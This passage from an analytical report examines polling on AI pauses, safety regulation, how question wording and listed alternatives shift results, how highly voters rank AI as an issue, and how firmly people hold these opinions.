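| CBS News and YouGov | Adults | Answers included slowing AI down and stopping it completely | Most common view was to slow down; very few would stop | | |
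| Quinnipiac University, pace | Adults | "Stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated"; slow down for the same purpose; keep the current pace; go faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down | 14% current pace, 5% faster | 4% |
| Quinnipiac University, standards | The same adults | Support or oppose making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% | 9% | 5% |

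Public First's American figures come from Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac's figures for keeping the current pace and going faster come from El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report.

Data for Progress found 20 points more support for a pause than Public First did. Undecided people account for some of that gap, since 22% of Public First's respondents took no side, compared with 7% of Data for Progress's. Among people who took a side, support was 73% in the Data for Progress poll and 61% in the Public First poll, a gap of 12 points. The samples may explain part of the difference in undecided people, because Data for Progress polled likely voters, who tend to have more opinions about politics than adults in general.

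Wording plausibly explains much of the remaining 12 points. Public First gave people a reason to continue, the significant benefits, while Data for Progress asked them to support or oppose a proposal, a format that encourages people to agree. On the other hand, Public First also gave a fairly appealing argument for pausing, that AI is already good enough. Data for Progress combined two measures in one question, so people who wanted to ban superintelligence but keep developing everything else couldn't answer accurately. Common Dreams describes the proposal without printing the question, so its readers can't tell whether respondents heard Sanders's name. If they did, the 63% support among Republicans is more impressive.

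Events are a poor explanation for the difference. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published his call to slow frontier AI development before Public First started its interviews. If warnings like his had persuaded many people, Public First should have found more support than Data for Progress did, not less.

Quinnipiac's 30% for stopping is far below Public First's 48% for a pause, but Quinnipiac also offered the milder option of slowing down, which 47% chose. If both firms reached the same kind of people and nothing else in the questions mattered, that 47% would have had to choose other answers in Public First's poll. About 18 points would have gone to the pause, about 12 to continuing and the rest to "don't know". This is a rough estimate, but it is a plausible picture of how people who want a slowdown would answer if they had to choose between a pause and full speed.

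Quinnipiac found that 30% of people would stop "powerful" AI systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS asked about stopping AI completely, without either limit, and found very few people in favor. Both polls sampled adults nationwide, so differences between the samples are unlikely to explain much of such a large gap.

Quinnipiac asked the same people both questions, so a difference between samples can't explain the gap in the results. Safety standards had 86% support, but only 77% wanted to stop or slow down. At least nine points of the support for standards therefore came from people who chose neither. Supporting a rule "even if" it slows development means tolerating a slowdown, and campaigners who quote the 86% as support for one are claiming too much.

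*Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, asked only whether safety or innovation was their priority for AI. Safety led innovation by 76% to 12%. The question mentioned no policy, so respondents could choose safety without giving anything up.

Public First's results from abroad are useful because the firm asked the same question in every country over the same three days. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, and support for continuing ranged from 31% to 40%. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian account of Politico's article, reported that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe wanted a pause whatever their politics. That overstates the results, because only Britain had a majority for a pause, and Americans who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024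 were split, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing.

### Eight framings and a data center

The AI Policy Institute has measured how much wording changes its own results. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in web panels on 10–11 June and asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. In five, respondents had to choose between an oversight approach and something lighter. In the other three, they could support or oppose a single proposal.

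| Framing | For oversight | Against, or for the lighter option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Support or oppose mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
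| Support or oppose a formal review before release | 65% | 19% |
| Support or oppose federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

The majority for oversight varies by 19 points across the eight items. AI Policy Institute writes in its online summary that "the size of the oversight majority depends on the question." But the items differ in policy as well as wording. Someone can want safety testing before release and not want national-security officials to do it. The 19-point range therefore overstates the effect of wording alone.

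Formal review offers the closest test of question format because it was asked both ways. It got 68% as a forced choice and 65% as a support/oppose question, a difference well within chance. Forced choices did not produce lower support overall, as they would be expected to if people's tendency to agree with survey questions had badly inflated support in the other format. The 78% who chose standards over "no regulation" are unsurprising, since the alternative was unusually weak. It placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, while the standards option specifically promised to prevent AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control. Even so, 62% preferred government-led standards to company-led ones, an alternative the industry does defend.

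Changing the alternative had a much bigger effect on support for a ban. The institute described a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The ban won by 63% to 17% against no regulation but lost by 66% to 21% against mandatory standards. Both results make sense if most people rank standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. The institute similarly read the 63% more as a rejection of no regulation than as a call for prohibition.

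The same thing happened with data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. When the alternative to a ban was a local data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow the center. When the alternative came with guardrails, including security standards and job protections such as retraining, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose to allow the center. The ban was worded identically both times, so the 19-point drop is the survey's strongest evidence that the alternative affects people's answers.

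The 19-point difference is well beyond the margin of error. The institute reported a margin of 4.2 points for the full sample. If random halves had seen the two versions, the margin would be about 6 points for each half and about 8 for the difference between them, although the usual caution about margins in opt-in samples applies. A third of the ban's supporters preferred a ban to an unregulated data center, but a regulated data center to a ban. The first question didn't let them express that, so the result doesn't mean they were insincere.

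### Naming China

Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would let China take the lead in AI. In a September 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, YouGov presented that argument in five differently worded questions, and a majority rejected it each time, Vox reported. In one, 67% said the US should restrict how powerful AI models can become even though American companies might fall behind China, and 14% disagreed.

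The pattern held in later polls by other firms. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz 2026) describes two surveys of registered voters by Change Research, the polling firm where Swartz works. In March 2025, a majority preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive globally. In April 2026, a majority still did when the question mentioned potentially ceding the lead to China. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Another AI Policy Institute poll, reported by TIME, also found that majorities of both parties favoured some limits.

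Respondents do care about China. In the 2025 Change Research survey, a majority also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's development. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 69% thought it important to compete with China on AI, and 81% prioritized safety over staying ahead, so at least half the sample held both views. The Los Angeles Times reported that slightly under half of respondents in AP-NORC's poll called competing with China extremely or very important. Quinnipiac's higher figure probably includes people who thought it somewhat important.

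Two rough comparisons suggest that mentioning China reduces support for slowing AI only slightly, but nobody has published an experiment that tests the same question with and without the mention. In the AI Policy Institute's July 2023 poll, 90% of people who took a side chose slowing down over speeding up. That September, 83% of those with a view backed restrictions despite the risk from China. In the September 2026 poll of likely voters, 86% of those with a view chose safety over innovation. When Fox News set careful development against staying ahead of countries like China in December 2025, 80% preferred careful development. The gaps are seven and six points, though each comparison involves different questions and different samples.

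The order in which a question presents the trade-off may matter more than whether it mentions China. Most of these questions start with a rule people like and then raise competition with China as a drawback. A pollster could instead start with the American lead and ask how much risk is acceptable to keep it. Public First asked something close to that in September 2026, and almost half of Trump's voters said the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. Digi24 reported that majorities in several of the six countries would accept falling behind in return for a more responsible approach.

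### Who paid for the poll

Many of the highest figures for public support for caution on AI come from groups that want caution. When the AI Policy Institute's first poll appeared, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that the institute "favors a cautious approach to AI deployment". According to the institute's *New Polling*, its sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, campaigns for AI policies.

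Rethink Priorities, which is not hostile to AI safety, raised two concerns in 2023 beyond sponsors' choices of questions and headlines. It tried to reduce "demand effects", in which respondents guess what the pollster wants to hear, and it worried that people might be giving "pseudo-opinions" on such an unfamiliar subject. Vox, in an article sympathetic to the institute's findings, conceded that answers about a technology that doesn't exist yet are hard to interpret.

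The AI Policy Institute has replied to some of this criticism. It publishes every question in full, says that it pairs each option with its strongest objection and avoids "advocacy-push items", and gives less weight to people who fail attention checks. It also notes that in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions in identical words, and the results matched closely. This is a good response to doubts about its panel, but it doesn't address criticism of the questions, because YouGov asked the same ones. After its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute instead encouraged independent researchers to run more studies of their own.

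Pollsters who aren't campaigning on AI have since found similar majorities for rules and caution. In a Fox News poll, 80% favoured careful development, and in a Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured safety standards, compared with 78% for the AI Policy Institute's most popular framing. A Demand Progress campaign page cites Gallup's finding that 80% want the government to prioritise AI safety even if it slows development, which suggests that campaigners don't need to write their own questions to show high support.

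The sponsor's effect is harder to judge in questions about a pause. The lowest recent American figure on a plain choice between pausing and continuing, 48%, comes from Politico, a news organisation. Public First, which ran the poll, is not connected to the American political group Public First Action (GZERO Media, 2026). But Politico's question was also the one that gave people a reason to continue, so the effect of its sponsor can't be separated from the effect of its wording. The AI Policy Institute's survey helps somewhat. The group wants tighter control of AI, but only 21% of voters chose a ban in one of its questions because it had changed the alternative. Fox News, which does not campaign on AI, also warns beneath its results that "question wording and order can influence results" (Fox News, 2026).

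## How high does AI rank among voters' concerns?

In 2026 polls, AI ranked near the bottom whenever people had to choose between issues, and more people picked it when the question was less restrictive. About 1% of Americans named it as the country's main problem in September. Around the start of June, 6% of voters put it in their top two issues, and in October, 35% of adults counted it among the most important issues for their vote. The economy scored far higher wherever pollsters asked about it in the same way.

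### In people's own words

Gallup's monthly question about the country's most important problem is the strictest test of how high AI ranks. Its *Most Important Problem* table has no row for AI, so answers about AI presumably fall under "advancement of computers/technology". In September 2026, 1% of adults gave an answer in that category, while 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. The technology figure was 1% or lower every month from March to September, and tables that Gallup (2026) released in May show the same for each month back to November 2025.

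Gallup telephones about 1,000 adults each month, so a rounded 1% could be five to fourteen people, and a figure below half a percent is four people or fewer. Mentions of AI could double without changing the rounded figure in the table. AI's low score doesn't result from a one-answer limit, because Gallup lets people name more than one problem, which is why the September column adds up to 133%.

The category is also a poor fit for AI. A parent who complained about smartphones would probably be counted under technology, while a worker worried about losing a job to AI might be counted under unemployment. Only 1% named unemployment in September, though, so that category can't include many worries about AI and jobs. Some people angry about data centers and electricity bills might be counted under cost of living, but there is no way to tell how many.

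Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026) asked 1,793 adults which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. This question is more likely to pick up interest in AI than one about the nation's worst problem, because voters could want to know a candidate's views on AI without thinking it the worst problem. Pew's category, "Tech/AI", also names the subject. It drew 2% of responses, compared with 27% for economic issues and 7% for immigration. Another 27% gave no answer or said they didn't know. Leaving out everyone who named no issue, AI's share is about 3%.

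In October, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters to name the most important problem. Inflation was the most common answer, at 22%. YouGov sorted the answers into 17 named categories, including education and media, which both rounded to 0%. AI had no category, and 2% of answers went into "other". At most 2% of voters therefore named AI, unless YouGov filed some answers about it under another heading, such as the economy.

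AI doesn't seem to be the top concern even when people can name several problems. In December, AP-NORC (2025) asked adults to name up to five problems the government should work on in 2026. The most common answers were economic issues, immigration, personal finances and healthcare.

There is much less evidence from other countries. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries between March and October 2025 and asked them to name their country's most important problem. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) ranked the economy, work, governance and safety highest worldwide. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reported that Americans named politics first, as people did in only eight other countries. Some people who named work may have been worried about automation. The interviews took place before the incidents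 of 2026, so they don't measure whether those incidents worried people abroad.

### Choosing from a list

A split-ballot experiment in Pew's July survey shows how much offering a list of issues affects answers. The other half of the sample, 1,761 adults, answered the same question about candidates but picked from five issues or typed in their own.

| Issue | Own words | From a list |
|---|---|---|
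| The economy | 27% | 47% |
| Healthcare | 4% | 19% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% |
| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% |
| Education | 1% | 5% |
| Technology or AI | 2% | Not on the list |

Part of the rise comes from people who couldn't think of an issue until they saw some, since only 2% skipped the list version. Among people who named any issue, showing the list raised the economy from about 38% to 48% and healthcare from about 6% to 19%.

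AI might also have gained from being on the list, though it is unclear whether it would have risen sharply like healthcare or barely moved like foreign policy. People who cared about AI could still have typed it in. Pew sorted the typed answers into government ethics and Trump, Social Security, "all of the above" and 3% for everything else, so at most 3% wrote in AI.

Other pollsters also leave AI off their lists. In February 2026, Rasmussen Reports asked likely voters which of eight issues would matter most in the midterms (*Questions*, 2026). The list included climate change and energy policy but not AI. Leaving AI off is reasonable when 1% or 2% of people bring it up, but it means that many polls can't measure how prominent an issue is until it is already prominent.

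The question format matters less for an issue that everyone already thinks about. Napolitan News Service, an American polling outlet, asks voters in both formats, and economic issues came out on top in each (Napolitan News Service, 2026). In the list version this spring, 27% chose the economy (Napolitan News Service, *In Standard List, Economy Remains Top Issue, Then Inflation*, 2026).

The Argument, an American magazine, did include AI when it surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 6% listed it as one of their top two issues. In the same poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. The headline of Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, refers to the share who thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. "Don't care" is an overstatement, because the 25% could include people who ranked AI third,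 behind rent and medical bills.

In the poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, and 25% thought so without ranking AI highly among their concerns. Only about 2%, then, both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else who ranked AI highly. Rounding could make the true gap somewhat larger or remove it, but believing that AI may kill everyone evidently did little to make voters rank it higher.

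*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, an early 2026 slide deck from Democratic pollster David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, also ranked AI low, at 29th of 39 issues, but reported that it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the past year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that AI had passed guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion, and said it would probably be a major issue in the midterms.

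That prediction relies too heavily on the ranking. Blue Rose's slide shows neither the question nor the sample behind it, and ranks don't show how far apart issues are, so the 20th and 29th could be separated by one point or twenty. An issue near the bottom also has more room to rise than one near the top. Some of the comparisons are probably out of date. Gasoline cost 34% more in September than a year earlier, according to *Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns, National Debt Near The Bottom* (Rowland, 2026), so gas prices may well have passed AI in the ranking since.

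The share of voters who pick an issue depends as much on how many choices the pollster allows as on which issues it lists. *Voters Say*, from America's New Majority Project, which is associated with the Republican Newt Gingrich, found that 26% of voters picked the cost of living as their top issue. When the same people could name three issues, 57% included it. The Argument's 6% for AI is the share who put it in their top two, so it would be lower in a poll that allowed one choice and higher in one that allowed three.

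Senior congressional staff ranked voters' concerns in the same order. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them to name the three issues that would matter most to voters in November. Of those staff, 93% named inflation, 74% the economy, 37% healthcare and 6% AI and data centers. This 6% is a share of staff, not voters, so it matches The Argument's figure only by chance.

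### Watching choices instead of asking about them

These methods assume people know what matters to them. A pollster can avoid this assumption by changing what people see and recording whether it changes whom they support. Blue Rose pooled its survey experiments on more than 1,000 social-media-style videos tested between January 2025 and March 2026. Videos with a populist message about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did.

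If that holds up, an issue can rank 29th and still win votes once a campaign raises it. But the deck's sample script promises a guaranteed new job to anyone who loses one to AI, income protection up to $250,000, free healthcare and protected housing, all paid for by corporations and billionaires. Voters might like those offers just as much without AI. A fairer test of AI's importance would keep the offers the same and change only the threat, for example by telling half the sample that imports were taking the jobs. The experiments also measured reactions moments after people watched a video. Those reactions will usually be stronger than the effect weeks later, when people vote.

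### Rating AI on its own

The share of people who call AI important rises sharply when a poll lets them choose as many issues as they like. AP-NORC surveyed 1,119 adults on 8–12 October. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that 85% counted the economy among the most important issues for their vote, 84% the cost of living, 69% healthcare, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI. The figures add up to 337%, so respondents chose more than three of the five issues on average. AI's share was substantial, but it was the lowest of the five.

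Voters normally rate several issues as very important. In *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026), a Pew report on a survey that ended on 4 October, a majority of registered voters called each of six issues very important to their vote. The shares ranged from 57% for foreign policy to 84% for the economy. The average voter gave that rating to four of the six.

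Gallup used a stricter measure, counting only voters who rated an issue "extremely important". It interviewed 1,057 registered voters by telephone on 1–19 October. UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* reports 50% each for the economy and healthcare, 47% for the Iran war and about 40% for immigration, with climate change last of 11 topics at 29%. EconoTimes reports 30% for data center construction, which was roughly tied with climate change given the margin of error of about four points.

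The share of voters calling an issue extremely important ranges only from 29% to 50%. On this scale data centers look more than half as important as the economy, although when Gallup asked an open-ended question in September, 31% named the economy or other economic problems and 1% named technology. Data center construction also isn't quite the same subject as AI. Some of the voters who called it extremely important were probably thinking of electricity bills or noise, not how fast anyone should develop AI. Saad (2026) reported for Gallup in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did, so a higher Democratic rating for any one issue may simply mean that Democrats were more worked up about the election.

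Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) argues for a much higher rank. It cites a September 2025 Heatmap poll in which Americans favoured building data centers by 44% to 42%. By 2026, 64% told Reuters/Ipsos that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about their electricity rates. Opinion has clearly turned against data centers, and Kiley and colleagues likewise found that 61% of voters dislike officials' support for building them locally, while 8% like it. But none of these polls asked people to compare data centers with other issues, so they can't show that data centers are a top issue. The rating in CBS News' exit polls, where over half of voters called data centers a major factor, has the same limitation, though CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) notes that they were not the most crucial factor.

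The loosest questions are about what government should do and don't mention voting. In May 2026, 77% of respondents to a Fox News poll called regulating AI extremely or very urgent. In September, 91% told Quinnipiac University that AI guardrails were important. Counting a second answer such as "very" greatly raises the figure for any issue. In Gallup's October survey, 47% called the Iran war extremely important to their vote and another 30% called it very important, which also adds up to 77%.

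### How 1%, 6%, 35% and 77% can all be right

| What people had to do | Poll (2026) | AI | The economy in the same poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the country's main problem, unprompted | Gallup, September | 1% (technology) | 31% (all economic problems) |
| Name one issue candidates should discuss, unprompted | Pew, July | 2% | 27% |
| Pick their top two issues | The Argument, May–June | 6% | |
| Say whether it is among the most important issues for their vote | AP-NORC, October | 35% | 85% |
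| Rate its importance to their vote, counting only "extremely" | Gallup, October | 30% (data center construction) | 50% |
| Rate how urgent regulation is, counting "extremely" and "very" | Fox News, May | 77% | |

Carol, the hypothetical voter who somewhat supports a pause, can illustrate how these figures fit together. She thinks the government should hurry up and regulate AI, so she is one of the 77%. When asked which issues matter most to her vote, she names prices, healthcare and the war, so she isn't among the 35%. Her sister, who works in graphic design, does count AI among the most important issues, but chooses prices and healthcare when limited to two. Carol's neighbour, who reads every AI bill, puts AI in his top two, but he has just watched the news from Washington when Gallup calls, so he names the government instead of AI.

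The more a poll question makes people choose among their concerns, the fewer choose AI, because some who care about it care more about something else. This reduces the economy's numbers far less, so its lead over AI grows from about 2.4 to 1 in AP-NORC's rating to 13 or 14 to 1 in Pew's open question and roughly 30 to 1 in Gallup's, though rounding makes the last ratio very imprecise.

The groups in these polls can't be treated as subsets of one another. The polls sampled different populations, some adults and some registered voters, over five months, and asked about subjects ranging from AI in general to regulation and data centers. It doesn't follow, for example, that exactly 6 of AP-NORC's 35 percent would put AI in their top two. But the strict and loose questions still give a plausible range for the election, from perhaps one or two voters in a hundred who had AI in mind unprompted to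 about a third who were at least willing to say it counted.

### Wlezien's objection

If Wlezien is right, answers to the open question depend on both how bad a problem looks and how much people care about it. Pew Research Center's inflation figures show how much the first can change on its own. In May 2024, under President Biden, 80% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats called inflation a very big problem. By April 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 55% and 74%, according to Pew's *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (2026). Republicans probably still cared what groceries cost but thought the country was handling prices better under Trump.

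How many people name an issue also depends on what other problems the country has. In June 2020, half of American adults told Pew that unemployment was a very big problem. In July, only 9% named any economic problem in Gallup's open question, compared with 86% in February 2009, during the financial crisis. Covid had pushed the economy down the list while millions were out of work. An issue can therefore score 9% when half the country thinks it is serious. AI's 1% can't by itself show that people think AI is unimportant.

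Carol's total was 3.2 for prices and 1.2 for AI, which has half the weight. If alarming news about AI led her to raise its problem score from 6 to 10, its total would rise only to 2.0, and she would still name prices. AI would come first only if she also rated the price problem below 5. Among voters like her, no amount of bad news about AI would change Gallup's figure, however much it changed their opinions.

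A better measure would ask people separately how important AI is to them and how big a problem it is now, and would repeat both questions over time. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) charts ratings of 13 national problems, some as far back as 2016. The list includes unemployment but not AI. The share of people who call unemployment a very big problem rose from 25% in February 2025 to 36% in April 2026. Fear of AI could explain part of the rise, but the share rose 18 points among Democrats and four among Republicans, which looks more like a reaction to the economy under Trump.

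### Did the summer of 2026 move AI up the list?

Gallup's technology figure was below 0.5% in May, June and July, then 1% in August and September. It hadn't reached 1% two months in a row since at least November 2025, and the timing fits the summer's incidents. But the figure was also 1% in December and April, and the change may amount to about six people in a thousand. Interviewing for the September poll began on September 1, before company leaders called for a slowdown that month. There is no sign of AI in YouGov's October poll, which came after those calls.

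Major shocks can change how people answer this question. In the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46% of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was the top problem, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026). After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, the share naming the government rose nine points to 29%. Any effect the incidents with AI agents had on public opinion was smaller than these.

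The effect of a shock can also fade before an election. In June 2022, just after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Gallup found that 55% of voters called gun policy extremely important, level with the economy. Four months later, after Congress had passed a gun law, the figure was 17 points lower. AI's rating may likewise have jumped by late July and fallen back to AP-NORC's 35% by October, or it may have risen steadily all summer. Either is possible, because pollsters don't seem to have asked the same rating question about AI before and after the incidents.

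Other concerns had also grown by the autumn. The Center Square, an American news service, asked registered voters to choose their top three issues from a list. The share choosing inflation rose from 37% in March to 41% in August and 46% in October, Rowland reported, although October's list had two more options than March's. In Gallup's open question, mentions of war in the Middle East rose from 3% in July to 7% in September. Voters limited to three picks must drop one issue to add inflation, so AI could have slipped down the list over the summer even as more people worried about it.

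The fast rise Blue Rose reported came before the summer, so the incidents can't have caused it. The most likely reading of these polls is that AI's importance to voters grew from a low base through 2025 and early 2026 and may have grown a little more over the summer, while concern about prices and the war grew faster. AP-NORC could test this by repeating its October question, ideally in a month when gasoline is getting cheaper.

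## How strongly and how steadily do people hold these views?

Someone can rank AI below prices and healthcare and still have a firm opinion about it, meaning they feel strongly, give the same answer months later and keep it after hearing the other side. Many people who want caution on AI hold that view fairly mildly, though most people who feel strongly about AI want caution. Support for government rules looks the steadiest. Support for a pause or a ban looks softer, and no pollster seems to have asked the same people about a pause or a ban twice.

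### Strong views and mild ones

In Verasight's 2025 poll, 36% of adults strongly favoured a temporary pause and 31% somewhat favoured one. About 5% strongly opposed it, which left nearly six in ten with no strong view either way.

Polls that ask whether AI is moving too fast rarely ask how strongly people feel about it. The nearest substitute is Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*, a survey of 1,000 adults in January 2024. The question gave a reason for each side and asked people to answer on a scale from 1 (speed up) to 7 (slow down). It found that 47% leaned towards slowing down, 24% leaned towards speeding up, and 29% chose the midpoint. Only 24% chose 7, the strongest answer in favour of slowing down.

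Other pollsters have published the strength of answers on related questions.

| Question | Strongly cautious | Mildly cautious | In between or unsure | Mildly favourable to AI | Strongly favourable to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause, 2025 (Verasight) | 36% | 31% | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| Slow down or speed up, 2024 (Verasight) | 24% | 23% | 29% | 15% | 10% |
| More concerned or more excited, June 2026 (AI Policy Institute) | 34% | 22% | 25% | 13% | 5% |
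| New data centers in your area, June–July 2026 (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 44% | 16% | 25% | 9% | 5% |
| AI programs good or bad for America, March 2026 (Napolitan News Service) | 19% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 12% |
| AI good or bad for society, October 2026 (The Pulse of NH, on an Ipsos poll) | 17% | 40% | | 40% | 2% |

The columns are only roughly comparable because the pollsters worded their strongest answers differently, and people are less likely to choose Ipsos's "extremely bad" than "strongly oppose". In every row, though, strong caution is more common than strong enthusiasm. The gap is narrowest in the Napolitan poll, which asked about "programs like ChatGPT", perhaps because people feel warmer towards a product they use than towards AI in general. Data centers provoke the strongest feelings, probably because the question was about one in the respondent's own area.

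It is easy to tell a pollster that you feel strongly. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) compared what people said with what they did. The study surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024 and offered them three petitions on automation and AI: one optimistic, one pessimistic and one balanced. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did so when given a link to the petition site Change.org.

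Some of that drop comes from the design. The polling company didn't allow the petition link next to the question, so people reached it only at the end of the survey, and some may not have wanted to sign in public. The petitions were also about jobs and automation, not a pause. Still, the people who signed weren't the most alarmed. Just over half chose the balanced petition, and 36% chose the pessimistic one.

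### Knowledge and use

Opinions based on little information are usually easier to change, so campaigners would have reason to worry if support for slowing AI came mainly from people who know little about it. Whether it does depends on how researchers measure knowledge.

Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey tested whether respondents knew what AI can already do. The 24% who scored highest were the most worried. Among them, 79% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. High scorers were also more impressed by some of the benefits. For instance, 91% of them called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts, compared with 68% of low scorers. Low scorers gave less weight to arguments on both sides, so their lower level of worry wasn't a sign of optimism.

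The test probably exaggerates the link between knowledge and worry. The correct answers included the statements that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. People who already feared AI would be more likely to get those right, however much they knew about the technology.

People who say they know a lot about AI hold quite different views. In the same survey, 46% of those who rated their knowledge advanced or expert supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people working in AI or machine learning. Self-rated expertise may reflect enthusiasm for AI as much as knowledge of it.

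People who use AI heavily are more hopeful about it, but they want regulation nearly as much as everyone else. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country negatively over the next ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. But 71% of non-users and 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap that could be due to chance. In the centre's spring figures, 43% of people who expected a very positive impact also thought the government had done too little. That figure is rough because the group had only 84 members, but it suggests that support for regulation extends well beyond pessimists.

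These comparisons can't show whether using AI makes people more hopeful or hopeful people use it more. Greater familiarity hasn't reassured the public overall. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, while trust in businesses to use it responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in the past year. Quinnipiac University also found that AI use rose as views of it worsened.

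### A steady public with shifting moods

Fear of losing control of AI has been steady across the public as a whole. In both August 2025 and October 2026, Reuters/Ipsos found that about 62% of Americans feared AI could get out of control. The share who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023.

General feelings about AI have changed more. Napolitan News Service asked registered voters whether programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America. They split 35% to 34% in June 2023, "good" led 48% to 28% by July 2025, and the two answers were tied at 39% in March 2026.

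Jones (2024), in *Support for AI Development*, found a similar rise and fall. Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, has surveyed 11 American adults every day since April 2024. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had rated their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 0.99 over the first 30 days and 0.46 over the last 30. Jones fitted two straight lines to the data and found that support rose by about 0.4 points a year until mid-April 2025, then fell by about one point a year. He calls this analysis speculative because each day's sample is tiny.

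Even at the end of the series, the average respondent leaned slightly towards agreeing. The agree/disagree format may have increased agreement, and Jones recruits from Prolific, a website whose volunteers may be more comfortable with technology than most people. But the result also fits CBS News's finding that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

People's answers may have changed partly because they now picture something different when they hear "AI". *What does the public think about AI*, a review by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes AI as a varied and shifting concept. Someone who thought of a homework chatbot in 2023 might think of a data center in 2026 and answer differently, even if her opinion of chatbots is the same.

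None of this shows whether individuals' views are steady, because Jones recruits new people each day and *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* excludes earlier participants from later rounds.

### Are these real opinions?

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic argument for doubting that people hold steady political views in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Researchers at the University of Michigan interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed their answers from one interview to the next when asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business.

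The correlation between people's answers was about the same over four years as over two. If they had been changing their minds gradually, it should have been lower over four years. Converse concluded that fewer than a fifth of the respondents had a real and stable opinion on the question. The rest answered more or less at random. Pollsters call such answers nonattitudes and worry about them.

Christopher Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that the same pattern would appear if nearly everyone had a fixed opinion and the questions measured it badly. A woman who mildly favours public housing might say she agrees one year and isn't sure the next, because the question is vague and neither answer quite fits her.

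The disagreement is easier to see with a formula. Let *r* be the correlation between people's answers in two interviews, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else and 0 if the two sets of answers are unrelated. Let *ρ* be the reliability of the question, meaning the share of the variation in answers that comes from people's real views and not from noise. Let *s* be the correlation between their real views on the two occasions. If the question is equally reliable both times, then

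*r* = *ρ* × *s*

An *r* of 0.5 could mean that the question works perfectly and many people changed their minds (*ρ* = 1, *s* = 0.5). It could also mean that nobody changed their mind and the question is noisy (*ρ* = 0.5, *s* = 1). Two interviews can't separate these explanations, but under some simplifying assumptions three can:

*ρ* = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃

Here *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on. If all three correlations are 0.5, *ρ* is 0.5 and people's real views didn't change at all. If *r*₁₃ is 0.25 and the other two are still 0.5, *ρ* is 1 and the changes of mind were real.

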